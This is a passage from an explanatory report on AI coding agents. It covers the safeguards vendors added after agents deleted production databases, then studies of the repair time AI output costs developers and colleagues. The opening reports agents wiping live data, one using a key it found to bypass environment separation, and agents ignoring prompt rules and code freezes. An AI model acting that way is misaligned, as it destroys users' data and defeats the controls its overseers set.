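
Replit announced changes within 72 hours, according to SaaStr. It began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, and limited the agent to the development database by default. It also improved its checkpoints, gave the agent access to its documentation, and planned a mode in which the agent can discuss the project but not change it. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes both databases as standard for every app in 2026.

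Railway now keeps deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, however the request arrives. Previously, it did this only for deletions that people made on its website. It also delayed the deletion of backups. For losses inside a working database, Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes a type of backup that can recover the data as it was just before a destructive command. Prisma, which makes database tools, announced a version without the reset command because agents kept wiping live databases (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*).

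Each of these changes prevents some ways of losing data but not others. PocketOS already had a separate test environment, but its agent used a key it had found to get past the separation. Railway's 48-hour delay protects whole volumes but not tables that a command deletes inside a database. An agent without access to Prisma's reset command can still delete tables in other ways.

Still, these safeguards have an advantage over a rule in a prompt because they don't depend on the model following its instructions. Controlled tests of rewinding agents also got better results when the harness restored the files. Wang and colleagues describe a typed prohibition as a request that an agent weighs against others, and the rules against destructive commands in Crane's project made no difference. After Replit's changes, SaaStr noted that the new planning mode still wouldn't enforce a code freeze, which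 Lemkin had originally asked for.

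## What repair costs people in working time

In the 20,574 coding sessions, about nine in ten of the agent mistakes that developers objected to led only to extra effort and lost trust, but the logs don't record how much time that effort took. METR timed developers in an experiment and found that AI made them slower.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers for the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

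Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for that task. When it was, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they could also work without AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The study measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without it) − 1.

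Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This estimate adjusts for difficulty, because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34%. The developers reported their own times, but on the tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was similar whether measured by recording length (25%) or by reported time (24%).

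Before the tasks, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. After the study, they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

### Reviewing, waiting and cleaning up

The researchers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 84 hours with reliable data. They also had survey answers and usage data from Cursor:

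| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI outputs that developers accepted in Cursor | under 44% |
| Working time spent reviewing and cleaning up AI output | about 9% |
| Working time spent waiting for AI output | about 4% |
| Developers who read every line of AI code | 75% |
| Developers who often had to make major changes to it | 56% |
| Developers who had to change it at all | 100% |

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. At these rates, the developer spends about 11 minutes reviewing and cleaning up and 5 minutes waiting. Together, these take less than the 19 extra minutes, so something else must also have added time. The recordings show that developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle slightly more often.

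The 9% probably understates the time spent on repair. Developers had already spent time asking for the outputs they rejected, and some then tried again with a different prompt. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and writing the code by hand. Time spent tracking down a bug in AI code may also have counted as ordinary debugging.

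Relatively little of the repair work seems to have fallen to other people. Developers spent an average of 15 minutes working on their code after a colleague had reviewed it when AI was allowed, and 9 minutes when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. These projects have strict standards, and every developer reported submitting only high-quality work, so the developers had presumably fixed most of the AI's errors before anyone else saw them.

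### Whether AI still slows developers down

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results that point towards a speed-up. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

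Both intervals include zero, and METR (2026) calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how large the change is. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Lower pay, now $50 an hour, probably made this worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time on each task hard to measure.

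The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. An outside reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an overall speed-up of 6%. The estimate rises to about 20% under assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that were chosen to favour a large effect.

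The newest controlled evidence comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study comparing two AI models. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. A computer can time a program automatically, so this task needs less human checking than most.

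The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experienced developers using early-2025 tools, and probably no longer holds. A net speed-up is much more likely with current tools, but its size is unknown because nobody seems to have published a randomized comparison of working with the latest tools and working without AI.

### Net speed and repair cost

A tool can save time overall and still leave people with a lot of repair work. These invented figures show the minutes that one task takes by hand and with two different tools. Tool A roughly matches the 2025 trial:

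| | By hand | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own coding and testing | 100 | 84 | 0 |
| Prompting and waiting | 0 | 24 | 15 |
| Checking and repairing AI output | 0 | 11 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 119 | 60 |

Tool B saves 40 minutes, while Tool A adds 19. But repair takes four times as long with Tool B as with Tool A, and accounts for three quarters of the developer's time. A faster tool can therefore turn a programmer's job largely into checking. If Tool B's output needed half as much checking and repair, the task would take about 38 minutes.

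Checking AI-written code can already take longer than generating it. In *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026), three coding tools each built a note-taking app. The fastest took 5 minutes and 20 seconds, but a person took between 14 and 19 minutes to inspect each app. Many developers would probably skip such a thorough inspection, which would save time but leave more errors for someone else to find.

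Better models haven't removed the need for repair. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees.

### Workslop

Someone who doesn't check AI output can leave a colleague to repair it. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab call the result "workslop", which they define as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward (Fortune, 2025). In August and September 2025, they surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States.

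BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of respondents had received workslop in the past month, and that each incident took an average of two hours to resolve. The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds* reports that respondents estimated 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. About 40% of the workslop came from peers, and staff sent 18% to their managers.

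BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop:

$186 × 12 months × 4,000 people ≈ $8.9 million.

Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $74 a month.

The survey's other figures are harder to reconcile. For someone who earns $40 an hour, $186 a month is less than five hours' pay, enough to cover two to three incidents. If those incidents were 15.4% of the work that person received, they would receive only about 15 pieces of work a month, and most office workers probably receive more. Perhaps respondents ignore most workslop and remember the few cases that took hours to fix.

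The survey relies on people's memories and on their guesses about how a colleague produced something. A recipient may blame AI for a bad memo that a person wrote. People's impressions of how AI affects their time can also be badly wrong. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. The survey also lacks a comparison with the time people spend fixing poor work that colleagues produced without AI.

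BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result. It presents workslop as a leadership problem and, on the same page as the survey's method, advertises its own platform as the solution. Kate Niederhoffer, who wrote about the findings with colleagues in *Harvard Business Review*, is a vice president of the company, according to Futurism. Stanford's involvement makes the survey more credible, but it doesn't improve the accuracy of the respondents' estimates. The survey is reasonable evidence that many workers feel they are cleaning up other people's AI output, but weak evidence of how many hours this takes.

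### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

Code review records are more reliable evidence because they don't depend on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

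The number of pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold. Because developers chose when and how much to use AI, the researchers can't say exactly how much of the rise AI caused, but they estimate that it raised the number between 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold. Across the company, pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

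The company coped mainly by using more automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how many pull requests people commented on. For every 100 pull requests before, 39 received a written comment from a person and 61 didn't. By April 2026, the 100 had grown to 310, of which about 65 received a comment and 245 didn't. People were commenting on more pull requests, but the number without a comment had quadrupled.

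The researchers found no clear sign that more bad code got through. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers caution that these measures can miss many defects. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, cites less reassuring data from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering work. Among the 22,000 developers covered, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output.

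At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. This elapsed time includes waiting, so it doesn't measure how many hours reviewers worked.

### Why the cost is easy to miss

If the developer using Tool B sends the code to a colleague without checking it, the developer has spent 15 minutes and can truthfully report saving 85. If the colleague then spends 45 minutes checking and repairing the code, the two together have saved only 40. A count of merged pull requests would record one finished change whoever did the repairs, just as the company's target recorded the higher output but not who reviewed it.

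Usage data has similar gaps. To estimate how much time coding agents saved its own staff, METR (2026) counted the 10-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message to the agent. This count can miss half an hour that someone spends reading the agent's code, and it leaves out the time a colleague spends reviewing the code in another program. Chat logs can show how often developers object to the agent's work, but not what happens after the work reaches someone else.

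Asking about more than speed could help. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) also asked about the value of AI, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leadership would find valuable. A sender who knew they had made extra work for their team might then report a smaller benefit.

### Correction as a normal part of delegating

People also review and correct work they delegate to other people. Developers reviewed each other's code long before AI could write it, and managers send back reports that need another draft. On this view, a tool that needs correction is no worse than a colleague who does, and counting all review time as a loss overstates how much time AI wastes.

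The code-review data partly support this. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than comparable human-written ones but did not go through more rounds of revision. He et al. interpret this as more engagement by reviewers rather than more rework by authors. For a single change, the extra time needed to review AI code rather than a person's code looks modest.

The larger loss of time comes from volume. Without AI, a person needs hours to write a long report, which limits how many bad ones they can send. With AI they can produce one in minutes, but the reader needs as long as before to read it. Correcting a person can also save time later, because they may not repeat the mistake. A correction typed into a chat may help only with that piece of work, unless the harness saves it for the next session.

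The person who checks delegated work normally benefits from the delegation, because someone else has done the rest. With workslop, the sender saves time and the recipient does the checking, often without having agreed to it.
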